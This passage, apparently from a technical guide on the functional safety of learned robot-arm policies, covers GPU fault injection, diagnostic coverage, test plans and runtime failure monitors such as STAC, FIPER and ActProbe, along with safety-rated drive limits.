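| The same, plus NaN and infinity | about 28,250 | 53% |
| The same, plus every zero | about 40,920 | 77% |

A watchdog that catches every hang and reported error covers about 53% of the cases. Adding a NaN check raises this by only half a percentage point, so it does little against a faulty GPU. The check is still worth having because it adds almost no overhead and also catches NaNs caused by software bugs.

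None of these percentages is a valid DC figure, mainly because those for NaN and zero are shares of corrupted values rather than of faults. Suppose one fault sets a million values to zero and 99 others each change a single value to another valid number. More than 99.9% of the corrupted values are zeros, but a check for zeros detects only one fault in a hundred. The study's data are probably skewed in this direction, because control faults often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks, mostly with zeros, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted much less.

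The cases also don't represent the failures of a robot's policy computer. Tung and colleagues studied only permanent faults, in a data-centre GPU, and counted combinations of a fault and a benchmark, so the same fault can appear several times. They did not estimate how often each fault occurs in service. A policy also runs many types of calculation in every inference, so a permanent fault that is silent in one may crash another, which would make it easier to detect than it appears from the table.

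A check for zeros inside the network would trigger constantly, because many values in a healthy network are zero. Checking the finished setpoints works better on the Franka arm, because joints 4 and 6 cannot reach zero and the range check rejects a setpoint of seven zeros. But if the zeros appear before the software converts the network's output to radians, they may become an ordinary posture near the middle of each joint's range. And if the software reuses its output memory, a calculation that doesn't run may leave the previous chunk there instead of zeros, which makes the fault look like stale data.

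Finally, a wrong value inside the network may never affect the setpoint. Later calculations may cancel the error or make it too small to matter.

### Which errors reach the arm

Errors in a finished setpoint are fairly easy to catch. Suppose joint 1 moves at a steady 0.5 rad/s, and a fault flips one bit of a 32-bit setpoint of 0.2 rad. The table shows which check first catches each of the 32 possible flips.

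| Check | Flips caught | Error in the setpoint (rad) |
|---|---|---|
| Position range | 1 | About 7 × 10³⁷ |
| Velocity | 9 | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| Acceleration | 4 | 0.004 to 0.03 |
| None | 18 | Up to 0.002 |

The checks catch 14 of the 32 flips, or 44%. The other 18 would each shift a tool that is 0.8 m from the axis by less than 2 mm. If the task tolerates that shift, these flips are not dangerous failures and do not belong in the diagnostic coverage calculation, so the checks catch all the dangerous flips. The designer therefore has to define "dangerous" before testing, preferably as a distance at the tool.

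An error inside the network is harder to detect, because it can shift all 50 setpoints of a chunk together. If the chunk starts at the arm's current position and moves smoothly to a point 10 cm from the intended one, it passes every check in the table.

Testers can measure how often this happens without moving a robot. They run the policy twice on the same recorded images with the same random seed, once with a flipped bit and once without. Each trial then has one of four results:

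- The program crashes or hangs.
- The setpoint checks reject the chunk.
- The checks accept the chunk, and it stays close to the fault-free one.
- The checks accept the chunk, but it moves the tool dangerously far from the fault-free path.

The last group contains the dangerous failures that the checks miss. Thousands of such trials can run overnight. The bit flips should follow a realistic pattern. In the template from Tung and colleagues, the tester chooses a type of corruption (zero, NaN, infinity or another valid number) with the frequencies they measured for a given part of the GPU, then repeats it at regular intervals in memory, as they observed. Flipping only single bits would not be enough, because single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the valid wrong numbers.

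### Fault studies on whole robots

Before learned policies became common, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (*MAVFI*, 2021) studied silent corruption in a simulated drone. The drone ran separate programs for perception, planning and control on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework. The researchers flipped a single bit once in each test flight.

In the environment with the most obstacles, these faults reduced the share of successful flights from 85.0% to 75.3%. Hsiao and colleagues then tried two detectors that made the software repeat a suspicious calculation. One learned a normal range for the change in each variable and raised the success rate to 83.0%. The other, a small neural network, learned how the variables normally change together and raised the rate to 84.7%. The range detector did worse because a corrupted value can still be within its normal range. Comparing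 several variables helps catch such values, as the agreement check between setpoints and measured positions does on the robot arm.

Repeating the calculation works because the fault is temporary. On a GPU with permanent damage, the second result would probably be wrong as well.

Flight success rate also doesn't measure diagnostic coverage. In the factory environment, 91.7% of flights with an injected fault succeeded without any detector, so the success rate was high even though no faults were detected.

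Faults in the drone's planning and control did more harm than faults in its perception. If one cell in its obstacle map wrongly became free space, the surrounding cells still marked the obstacle. This finding may not hold for a learned policy, which often has no separate map or planner.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent design, in which a language model plans the task and a smaller network chooses each action. The main test system was a Minecraft agent, injected with the kind of calculation errors that occur when a chip runs at too low a voltage. The agent's success rate fell sharply when about 1 in 50 million bits in the planner was wrong, whereas the smaller network tolerated error rates up to about 1 bit in 10,000.

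Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how often each network runs. One bad plan misdirects the agent for many steps, but the smaller network makes a new decision at every step and can correct its previous one. In the running example, a temporary fault likewise affects at most one chunk, or half a second of motion. Executing more of each chunk before replanning would lengthen the affected motion.

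They also added a circuit that replaces any impossibly large result with zero. This helps the agent finish its task but, like the limiters described earlier, hides the fault from later checks unless the circuit also reports its corrections.

Xie and colleagues measured task success, and Hsiao and colleagues did the same for flights. Neither study gives a diagnostic coverage figure that a robot designer could use.

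### How many trials are enough

If the checks detect a share *C* of all faults, the probability that they detect all of *n* independent faults is *C*ⁿ. For *C* = 99% and *n* = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the checks detect the fault in all 299 trials, the tester can therefore claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. The next table also shows how many trials the tester needs for the same confidence if the checks miss one or two faults.

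| Coverage to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted misses before testing starts, because adding trials after each miss until the miss rate is acceptable gives the checks extra chances to pass.

In the invented DC example, 60 detections in 60 trials support a coverage of only about 95%, not 100%. Using 95% for crashes and GPU hangs reduces the DC from 90.5% to 87%, before any similar correction to the other three rows. The designer would need more trials to claim medium coverage.

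The trials must also be independent. Tian and colleagues replayed 1,600 simulated faults with the same settings and random seeds, and every replay matched the original. Repeating one fault 299 times in such a simulator therefore counts as a single trial. Each new trial needs a different fault location, time or arm position, chosen at random.

A claim of 99% coverage applies only to the population of faults that the tester sampled. If all 299 trials were single-bit flips in setpoints, they provide no evidence about a frozen camera or a damaged GPU. To get one figure that covers every failure mode, the tester can draw trials in proportion to the failure rates. In the invented example, about 30 of the 299 trials would then be valid but wrong chunks. These are the hardest to detect, so they also warrant a larger, separate test.

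### A test plan for the running example

The time limits in this plan apply when joint 1 moves at 0.5 rad/s, so braking takes 50 ms.

| Injected fault | Check that should react | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Policy process ends, GPU hangs or computer loses power | Chunk timer | Arm stands still within 0.70 s of the last chunk |
| Chunks arrive every 0.6 s | Average interval | Arm slows after 11 late chunks (6.6 s) |
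| NaN in one joint value | Finite values | Controller rejects all seven values |
| Joints 1 and 3 swapped | Agreement with measured position | Controller rejects the setpoint if the joints are more than 0.05 rad apart |
| Camera repeats its last image | Image age | Arm stands still within 0.75 s of the last real image |
| New chunk starts 0.1 rad from the old plan | Step between chunks | Arm finishes the old chunk while it is recent enough, then brakes |
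| Two bad setpoints, with a varying gap | All value checks | Controller rejects both |
| Motion controller ignores a stop request | Safety controller | Motor power goes off and the brakes hold |
| Bit flips inside the network | None reliably | No limit; record the dangerous chunks accepted |
| No fault, normal production | None | At most one nuisance stop per eight-hour shift |

The last row is as important as the others, because a controller that stopped the arm every few seconds would pass most of the fault tests. As with the chunk timeout, 24 hours without a nuisance stop are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit of one per shift. If the plan permits two stops, the run has to last just over 50 hours. The record should also include rejected chunks and slowdowns, since they often increase before the stops do. The designer needs to repeat both the fault tests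 and the production run after changing a threshold, because a tighter limit usually improves the fault-test results but causes more nuisance stops.

Most of these tests can begin with the arm powered off and a program recording the commands it would have received. Tests of stopping time need the real arm, moving at production speed with a typical load. Nobody should be within the arm's reach, and the safety controller must stay active, even for the test in which the motion controller does not respond to a stop request.

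### What to repeat after a policy update

Retraining changes the network's weights but usually not the checks. If only the weights have changed, the tester can skip the tests that cut the power or end the process, because the timer runs on a separate machine and its code is unchanged.

The production run needs repeating after retraining, because the new policy may move faster, pause more often or make larger jumps between chunks. Suppose the old policy exceeded the jump limit once a day and the new one exceeds it once a minute. The check still works as designed, but the designer should find out why the jumps have increased before raising the limit.

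The bit-flip test on recorded images also needs repeating, since new weights change how an error spreads through the network. Chai and colleagues found large differences between models. Among models of the same design, the larger one crashed or gave a changed answer less often than the smaller one. In most models, how often a fault led to a wrong answer also varied widely between layers. The coverage measured with the old policy is therefore only a guess for the new one.

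Other changes require more:

- A different network design or chunk length affects inference time, so the tester has to measure the intervals between chunks again and repeat the timer tests.
- A new GPU, driver or compiler can change both timing and arithmetic. The NaN test has to run again on the production build.
- New camera or conversion software calls for the tests with frozen images, swapped joints and wrong units.
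- Any change to the motion controller's checks means repeating the whole plan.

Saving every injected fault with its random seed, as Tian and colleagues do, lets engineers replay the faults after an update and quickly see whether a check has stopped working. If the designer used the same faults to tune the checks, a new coverage claim needs a fresh random sample instead.

The test record should list the exact versions of the weights, software and hardware. Each chunk could carry the versions of the policy's weights and of the configuration file, so that the motion controller accepts only tested policies.

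## What the checks miss when the policy is confidently wrong

In the running example, the policy moves the gripper towards a person's hand at 0.3 m/s, with setpoints that are valid, timely and smooth. Fault injection cannot show how often the checks would catch this, because nothing has broken. Judging the checks against wrong decisions requires a different measure and a different kind of evidence.

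### Why diagnostic coverage does not apply

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is a ratio of hardware failure rates, so a wrong decision on working hardware does not change it.

The hypothetical policy computer in the previous section had 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and a DC of 90.5%. Suppose its policy also ignores hands, and someone's hand is in the gripper's path once per eight-hour shift. The DC would still be 90.5%, but the robot would make 125 million hazardous motions per billion hours, which is 125,000 times the hardware failure rate.

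Adding those 125 million events to the denominator would not fix the fraction, because the hardware failure rate is a property of the computer and is roughly the same in any cell with similar conditions, while the number of hazardous motions depends on how often people reach into the cell. If nobody reaches in, that number is zero even though the policy has the same flaw.

Misusing the term can also invalidate a safety calculation. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of the 100 dangerous scenes a team tests it on, and the team enters "DC = 90%" in the ISO 13849-1 calculation. The result would look like a performance level, but the 90% depends on which scenes the team chose.

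### What the standards offer instead

Functional safety standards normally control systematic failures by setting requirements for how people specify, build, review and test a system. This is difficult for a learned policy because nobody writes down its decision rules and nobody can review its weights line by line.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in 2024, sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety methods suit the technology. The policy in the running example is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, because every bad motion is another demand on the safety controller. The report has a separate usage level for this case. It recommends methods but contains no requirements, so a maker cannot claim conformity with it.

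ISO/IEC TS 22440 is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. Designers should check its publication status before they cite it.

ISO 21448 fits the problem most closely. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the intended function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a hand in a glove the same colour as the table. They test the hazardous scenes they know about and search for others, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A robot designer can borrow this method but cannot claim conformity, because the standard is written for road vehicles.

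None of the three provides a single percentage to replace DC. A more honest result is a detection rate for each hazard, reported with the conditions of the test. An invented record for the running example could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Gripper hits a hand in its path |
| Scenes | 200, with a dummy hand in random positions, bare or gloved, under two light levels |
| Motion | Joint 1 at 0.5 rad/s |
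| Counts as detected | Arm stands still before contact |
| Setpoint checks | 0 of 200 |
| Light curtain | 200 of 200 |
| Versions | Policy weights, checking software and safety program |

By the 3/*n* rule, this test would show with 95% confidence that the setpoint checks catch less than 1.5% of such scenes and the light curtain more than 98.5%. The figures apply only to scenes like those sampled, so a hand already inside the curtain when the arm started would need its own row. The record should also give the number of stops in matching scenes with the hand out of the way, because a check that always stops the arm detects every hazard.

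### Two scenes with the same setpoints

The zero in that table follows from an argument about information. In two hypothetical scenes, the arm is in the same position and the policy is reaching for the same part. In scene A, a person's hand rests on the table 30 cm to the side of the gripper's path. In scene B, the hand is in the path. The policy ignores hands, so it sends the same setpoints in both scenes. Those setpoints are right in scene A but injure the person in scene B.

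A check that receives only setpoints and robot state gets identical input from both scenes. A deterministic check therefore has to accept both or stop both, and a randomized check stops each with the same probability. Its detection rate in scene B equals its false-alarm rate in scene A, so a check that catches 90% of the dangerous motions also stops 90% of the harmless ones. A longer history, a better threshold or a larger neural network would not help, because the input does not include the position of the hand.

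This covers the timers, value checks and rate limits. It covers freshness checks too, because the camera image is current in both scenes.

### How far the argument holds

The argument assumes that the setpoints are identical, which is too strict. A hand changes the camera image and will probably change the policy's output a little. Many policies also start each chunk from random noise, so their setpoints differ between runs of the same scene. For these policies the limit becomes

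detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*

where *D* is the total variation distance between the setpoints from the two scenes. To find it, consider any set of possible setpoint sequences and compare its probability in scene A with its probability in scene B. *D* is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if the scenes produce setpoints with the same probabilities and 1 if their setpoints never overlap. If *D* is 0.1, a check that stops 1% of harmless runs can catch at most 11% of harmful ones.

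Before they build a monitor, designers can roughly test whether a policy's setpoints reveal a hand in the robot's path. They record images with a dummy hand in and out of the path, run the policy many times on both sets, and compare the resulting chunks of setpoints. If the hand changes the chunks no more than a new random seed does, the setpoints give a monitor very little information about whether a hand is there.

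The argument also assumes that the robot's state is the same, which stops being true at contact. Suppose the hand stops the gripper. The agreement check described earlier can shorten the contact but not prevent it, because it triggers only when the setpoint is 0.02 rad ahead of the joint, which is 12 mm at the gripper. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the arm is by then pressing on the hand with 24 N, on top of the initial impact.

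Fixed objects are an exception. A limit on tool height catches a motion into the table because the table is always there. The two-scene argument applies to anything that can move between runs, such as people, parts and other robots.

Accepting both scenes is also fine if the arm moves so slowly and gently that contact does no harm. The speed and force limits then protect the person, so no check has to detect the hazard.

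Finally, the argument doesn't apply to a check that gets information about the scene from another source, as filters that sense where people are do. Having a camera is not enough. *ActFovea* uses images, but it tests whether they are fresh and agree with the arm's motion, and a clear, current image of a hand can pass both tests.

### Erratic failures and steady ones

The best reply to the two-scene argument is that real policies rarely behave so steadily. When a scene differs from the training data, a policy may pause, jerk or change its plan with every chunk. If a hand on the table had that effect, a check could detect the problem from the setpoints. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

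*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans keep contradicting each other. In a task-progression failure, the policy behaves consistently but does not solve the task, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. The paper's monitor, Sentinel, has one detector for each kind.

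STAC is the detector for erratic failures. At each inference, the policy generates a batch of possible chunks instead of one, and STAC measures the distance between this batch and the previous one over the period that both cover. Batches matter because a policy may have two good plans, and a single sample can switch between them by chance. STAC adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

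The other detector is a general vision-language model. It receives the task description, the time limit and the video so far, and judges whether the robot is failing.

| Test | Failures caught by STAC alone | Failures caught by both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mainly erratic failures (simulation) | 99% | 100% |
| Two tasks with mainly steady failures (simulation) | 44% | 93% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot, 10 failures) | 80% | 100% |

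STAC raised false alarms in 6% of the successful box-closing runs, and the combination raised them in 13%. On the real robot, each stopped one of the ten successful runs.

STAC caught 99% of the erratic failures, which supports the reply that a policy failing erratically shows it in its commands. But it caught only 44% of the steady failures. By looking at the scene, the vision-language model caught most of the steady failures that STAC missed.

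Both detectors were slow. In box-closing runs with unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised an alarm after 14.7 s on average, and the vision-language model, GPT-4o, after 21.0 s. GPT-4o took an average of 14 s to answer a query. Newer models may be faster, but in the running example the gripper reaches a hand 30 cm away in one second.

Agia and colleagues accept the delay because they consider steady failures less urgent. That is reasonable for a misplaced box, but a gripper moving steadily towards a hand is urgent, and Sentinel would still leave it to the slow detector. The researchers acknowledge that their two kinds of failure may not cover every case. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, repeats that point and adds that Sentinel does not guarantee detection and is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

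### Monitors that look inside the policy

Later studies usually report ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. In the two-scene example, any monitor of setpoints and robot state scores exactly 50%.

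*SAFE* (2025) trains a small second network on successful and failed runs. This network estimates the likelihood of failure from the numbers in the policy network's last layer, before the policy turns them into actions. Because those numbers also depend on the camera image, they could differ between scenes A and B even if the setpoints did not. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the better of two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 78.0, which means that in about one in five pairs of a successful and a failed run, it rated the successful run as more likely to fail.

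The paper also tested STAC on other policies, with 10 sampled chunks per inference instead of the 256 in the original work. On π0-FAST, a vision-language-action policy, STAC scored 83 on familiar tasks and 85 on new ones. On π0, a related policy, it scored 47 and 48, no better than chance. A simpler version that compares single chunks scored 68 and 69 on π0, so the small batches may partly explain STAC's low scores. Even so, a designer cannot assume that failures will be as easy to detect in a new policy as they were in an old one.

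*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called FIPER that combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera image and joint readings are. A small network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network on familiar data, and its error is larger on unfamiliar data. The second measures the policy's uncertainty from the spread of a batch of sampled action chunks. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high for a while, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene.

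They tried several rules on five tasks, two of them on real robots:

| Rule | Failures caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals, simple threshold that varies with time | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals, threshold band with a false-alarm guarantee | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals, constant threshold with the same guarantee | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% |

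These are averages over settings that aimed for 1% to 10% false alarms. Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced false alarm rates above that range, at least partly because the guarantee covers only runs like the successful ones used for calibration, while the tests also included changed objects and starting positions.

In the running example, FIPER's main rule raises no alarm if the policy is confident, however unfamiliar the hand looks, because the uncertainty signal stays low. Römer and colleagues suggest letting either signal alone trigger an alarm where failures could endanger people. With the constant threshold, that rule would stop more than half of all successful runs.

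### ActProbe

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that setpoints are enough. Its monitor calculates two numbers from each new chunk, without using images, extra samples or the policy's internals.

The temporal consistency error is the average squared difference between the new chunk and the old one where they overlap. In the running example, 25 setpoints of seven joints overlap, which gives 175 differences. If the new chunk differs from the old one by 0.1 rad on joint 1 in all 25 setpoints and matches it on the other joints, the error is 25 × 0.1² / 175 = 0.0014 rad².

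The action chunk magnitude is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the chunk. Huang and colleagues expect small, smooth motions during normal progress and oversized corrections before a failure. The measure works best if the policy outputs changes in position. The policy in the running example outputs positions, so the magnitude would mostly reflect the arm's posture. Joint 4 held still at −2 rad for 50 setpoints would by itself give a magnitude of 2 × √50 ≈ 14. A designer would first have to subtract the arm's current position from each setpoint.

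A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier chunks, receives the two numbers, the elapsed time and, at the start, a numerical summary of the task description. It outputs a probability of failure for each chunk, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability so far exceeds a threshold. The network has about 24,000 parameters and adds only about 3 ms per chunk.

Huang and colleagues tested the monitor on five combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. LIBERO-10 has long tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa has household tasks. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the first quarter of each run, with the best competing monitor's score in brackets.

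| Policy and benchmark | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1 (79.6) | 71.4 (65.2) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 76.3 (80.9) | 73.8 (67.9) |
| GR00T, RoboCasa single-stage | 77.4 (74.2) | 76.3 (73.8) |
| π0.5, RoboCasa single-stage | 70.0 (74.9) | 73.8 (73.1) |
| π0.5, RoboCasa multi-stage | 82.7 (80.9) | Not tested |

The scores range from 70.0 to 82.7 and average 75.8. On new tasks, ActProbe beat every competitor, though in one case by less than a point. The setpoints of failing policies clearly contain useful information, often early in the run. But at the average score, the monitor still ranks about one pair in four wrongly.

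The results also leave open whether setpoints are better evidence than images. Römer and colleagues found failures harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. When Huang and colleagues reproduced FIPER for π0.5 on RoboCasa, it scored 67.0 on familiar tasks and 71.0 on new ones, slightly below ActProbe's 69.7 and 72.1.

Some of the 75.8 may come from the length of the runs, because a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one usually continues to the time limit. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a monitor of consistency between chunks reached a perfect ROC-AUC over 500 complete simulated runs, but the paper warns that such scores are unusable because run length reveals the outcome.

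Looking only at the first quarter reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the quarter is measured on each run's own length, a failed run that lasts twice as long contributes twice as many chunks, and ActProbe takes the highest score among them. With 12 chunks against 6, a monitor that produced independent random numbers would give the failed run the higher maximum two thirds of the time, a ROC-AUC of 67. ActProbe's outputs aren't random, so the size of the effect is unknown. The competing monitors had the same advantage, so the ranking of the monitors is more reliable than their ROC-AUC values.

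*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* recommends comparing only the runs still in progress at each replanning step. This matches how a monitor is used, since it judges runs that haven't finished, although late in the task the remaining runs that will succeed are all slow ones.

Detecting failures was much harder on a real robot. Huang and colleagues recorded a Unitree G1-D humanoid on two picking tasks, 12 attempts each, and replayed the recordings through monitors trained and calibrated in simulation. A monitor was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed attempt or stayed silent in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 6 of 12 attempts at picking up a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton, while the two competing monitors were correct in 1 and 5 of all 24 attempts. However, on each task, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct at least six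 times, depending on whether most attempts failed or succeeded. ActProbe's 11 correct results out of 24 do not support relying on it on a real robot, although the paper presents them as successful transfer.

None of these tests involved a person's hand. If the policy ignores the hand, consecutive chunks agree and the motions are the usual size, so both of ActProbe's signals look like those of a successful run.

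Disagreement checks can also be slow to respond. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a similar measure of disagreement between chunks and finds that it needs strong smoothing, because successful policies also change their plans. At the recommended setting, each new chunk contributes only 10% to the score, so after a sudden, lasting change the score takes seven chunks to move halfway to its new level. In the running example that is 3.5 s, during which a gripper moving at 0.3 m/s travels about a metre.

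### What false alarms cost

ActProbe's default threshold allows up to 15% of successful runs to trigger an alarm. Suppose the task in the running example takes 30 s, so the robot makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift and succeeds in 95% of them. If every alarm stops the arm, there could be 137 false stops per shift (15% of 912), compared with the one allowed by the test plan in the previous section.

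If the monitor also catches 70% of the 48 failures, it adds 34 correct alarms, so four alarms in five are false. A one-minute reset would raise the average time for a successful run from 30 s to 39 s. If a hand is in the gripper's path once per shift, operators would deal with about 170 other alarms for each time the monitor could protect someone, and they would soon start to reset it without looking.

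To allow only one false stop in 912 successful runs, the designer has to set the permitted rate to 0.11%. The calibration method takes its threshold from the scores of earlier successful runs, and for a rate *α* it needs at least 1/*α* − 1 of them, which is 911 runs here, against six for 15%. With exactly 911, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single odd run can determine it. Raising the threshold to reduce false stops also means catching fewer failures. Huang and colleagues tested settings down to 2%, which would still allow 18 false stops per shift, so their results do not show how many failures the check would still catch at 0.11%.

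The guarantee behind these percentages also holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. New lighting or a new part can raise the false-alarm rate above the permitted level.

A monitor like ActProbe is more useful when it triggers a milder response, such as slowing the arm, requesting a new plan or marking the recording for an engineer. These responses cause little disruption if the alarm is false. Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe to end unpromising attempts early while training a policy in simulation, where a false alarm only wastes a simulated attempt. The policy then reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps.

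### A failed task is not always a hazard

All four monitors aim to predict whether the robot will complete its task, which is a different question from whether it will hurt someone:

| | Nobody in danger | Someone in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | Normal operation | Gripper hits a hand, then places the part correctly |
| Task fails | Gripper misses the part | Arm swings off its path towards a person |

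A good task monitor raises an alarm for both cases in the bottom row and for neither case in the top row. Task success and safety also did not always coincide in the fault-injection runs by Tian and colleagues.

Training can make the top-right case worse. ActProbe learns from runs labeled only as success or failure. If a run brushes a person's arm but still delivers the part, it is labeled a success, and the monitor learns to treat such motions as normal. If that run has a high score and the designer uses it for calibration, it can also raise the threshold and make later alarms less likely. Safety needs separate labels, such as the smallest distance between gripper and hand or the highest contact force.

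A warning that a task will fail is useful whenever it can still save the robot time, but a warning about a hand in the arm's path has to come early enough for the arm to stop. The published detection times do not measure whether a warning would come that early.

### New tasks and shared blind spots

A check's performance on one task or policy often doesn't carry over to another. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one version of SAFE scored 77.3 for π0 on familiar tasks and 58.9 on new ones, while ActProbe's score fell from 80.1 to 71.4. When they trained ActProbe on one policy and applied it to another without retraining, it scored between 58.1 and 70.2, depending on the type of task.

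ActProbe also depends on the correct task description. On tasks such as opening doors and drawers, it scored 83.0 with the correct description and 49.1 with one from an unrelated type of task. On coffee-making tasks, the score fell from 82.3 to 40.0, worse than chance. If an operator selects the wrong task, that mistake could therefore mislead both the policy and the monitor.

A monitor can also miss the same things as the policy because it uses the policy's internal representation of the image, as SAFE and FIPER do. If the policy has learned to discard whatever distinguishes a hand from the table, the representation lacks that information. The monitor then receives the same input for scenes A and B, so the two-scene argument applies again, even though the hand is clearly visible in the camera image.

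Training a separate monitor on recordings of the same policy may not help. If no recording contains a hand, the monitor was never trained to recognize one. Its test data usually come from the same recordings, so testing would not reveal the problem.

Designers can look for shared blind spots by testing the policy and the monitor together on scenes that neither has seen, with hands, gloves, sleeves and tools in the gripper's path. The useful figure is how often the monitor raises an alarm in time when the policy moves dangerously. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous motion in 10% of these scenes and the monitor misses a hazard in 10% of them. Both would fail together in 1% of scenes if their mistakes were independent, but in 10% if the mistakes always occurred in the same scenes, in which case the monitor would add no protection.

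### Coverage by failure class

The next table compares the checks across the six classes of wrong setpoint. The five middle columns are inferences from how each check works and assume that the designer has placed and configured it correctly. The last column gives results measured on particular systems, not detection rates for the running example. "Setpoint monitor" means a monitor like STAC or ActProbe. The table omits black-channel protocols because they normally carry stop signals, not setpoints.

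| Failure class | Timers | Value checks | Freshness checks | Rate limits | Setpoint monitor | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yes | No | If old chunks repeat | No | No | Barr: a badly placed watchdog reset the controller after 1 of 24 task failures |
| Late | Yes | No | If the data are too old | No | No | None |
| Malformed | No | Most | No | Some | Some | None |
| Frozen or stale | If no new chunks arrive | No | Yes | No | Some | *ActFovea*: stopped the arm in every simulated run with frozen cameras |
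| Discontinuous | No | Large jumps | No | Yes | Often | Agia and colleagues: STAC caught 99% of failures in a simulated task with mainly erratic failures |
| Confidently wrong | No | No | No | No | Only if the hazard changes the setpoints | Agia and colleagues: STAC caught 44% of failures in simulated tasks with mainly steady failures; no result for hazards to people |

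## Limiting harm without trusting the setpoint

A check that receives only setpoints cannot detect whether a hand is in the arm's path. A designer can instead assume that the policy will send the worst setpoint the checks allow, at the worst moment, and show that safety-rated functions keep the result tolerable. In the running example, the worst case is then a swing at joint 1's top speed, with the tool moving towards a person at 2.1 m/s, rather than a slow reach at 0.3 m/s.

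This argument can rely only on safety-rated checks. The motion controller's acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² has no safety rating, so the designer also has to consider what the arm could do if that limit failed.

### What the rule saves and what it costs

With this rule, the designer doesn't need a failure probability for the policy. Suppose the function that limits the arm's speed has PL d, which means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Even if the policy sent a hazardous setpoint every second, the result could be intolerable only if that function failed.

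The alternative is to show that the policy itself makes a dangerous error less than once in a million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, this would take three million hours of testing without an error, or about 340 years on one robot. The designer would have to repeat the testing after every retraining.

The rule slows the robot. With an acceleration of 8 m/s², moving a part 0.6 m takes 0.55 s if the tool may reach 2 m/s, and 2.4 s if it may only reach 0.25 m/s. The rule has much less effect on a policy that normally moves the tool at 0.3 m/s, because the same move already takes about 2 s.

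The rule also reduces the arm's usable reach, because the arm needs room to stop after it crosses a position limit. If the safety controller takes 0.1 s to react and the tool then brakes at 8 m/s², the tool travels another 45 cm when it starts at 2 m/s, but only 3 cm when it starts at 0.25 m/s. The designer has to put the limit at least that far from the area where people work, so a slower arm can use more of the table.

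The Franka arm in the running example cannot combine safety-rated speed monitoring with its research interface, so its designer has to assume full speed and keep people away from the moving arm. Joint 1 takes 0.26 s to stop from top speed, or 0.36 s including the reaction time. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 72 cm in 0.36 s. The light curtain must therefore be at least 72 cm from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus the allowances in ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices. A designer who trusted the policy to stay at 0.5 rad/s would calculate a distance of only 30 cm, which is too short if the arm ever moves faster.

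### Drive functions that act on measured motion

Other arms can limit motion through their drives. IEC 61800-5-2 defines several functions for this in addition to the stops described earlier. The settings below are for the imagined version of the running example, in which each joint has a safety-rated drive.

| Function | What it monitors | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Speed | 0.31 rad/s at joint 1, or 0.25 m/s at a tool 0.8 m away |
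| Safely limited position (SLP) | Angle | Joint 1 stays on the side of the table away from people |
| Safely limited acceleration (SLA) | Acceleration | 10 rad/s² at joint 1 |
| Safely limited torque (SLT) | Motor torque | 20 Nm at joint 1, or 25 N at the tool |
| Safe operating stop (SOS) | Position at standstill | Joint 1 stays within 0.01 rad while someone reaches in |

These functions use measurements because a command shows only what the software requested. If a drive fault makes joint 1 turn at 2 rad/s after a command of 0.2 rad/s, a check on the command passes, but a check on the measured speed triggers. The speed check would also trigger if the policy, interpolator or motion controller had caused the error. The measurement must be safety-rated, since a position sensor that slips on its shaft could report a stationary joint while the arm moves.

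A speed limit of this kind usually triggers a stop after the joint has exceeded it, so the peak speed is higher than the setting. If the reaction takes 10 ms and the joint accelerates at 10 rad/s², its speed rises from 0.31 to 0.41 rad/s and the tool reaches 0.33 m/s. If the unrated acceleration limit has failed and the motor can accelerate the joint at 50 rad/s², the tool reaches 0.65 m/s. The designer should use the peak speed in the safety argument, or add SLA to limit it.

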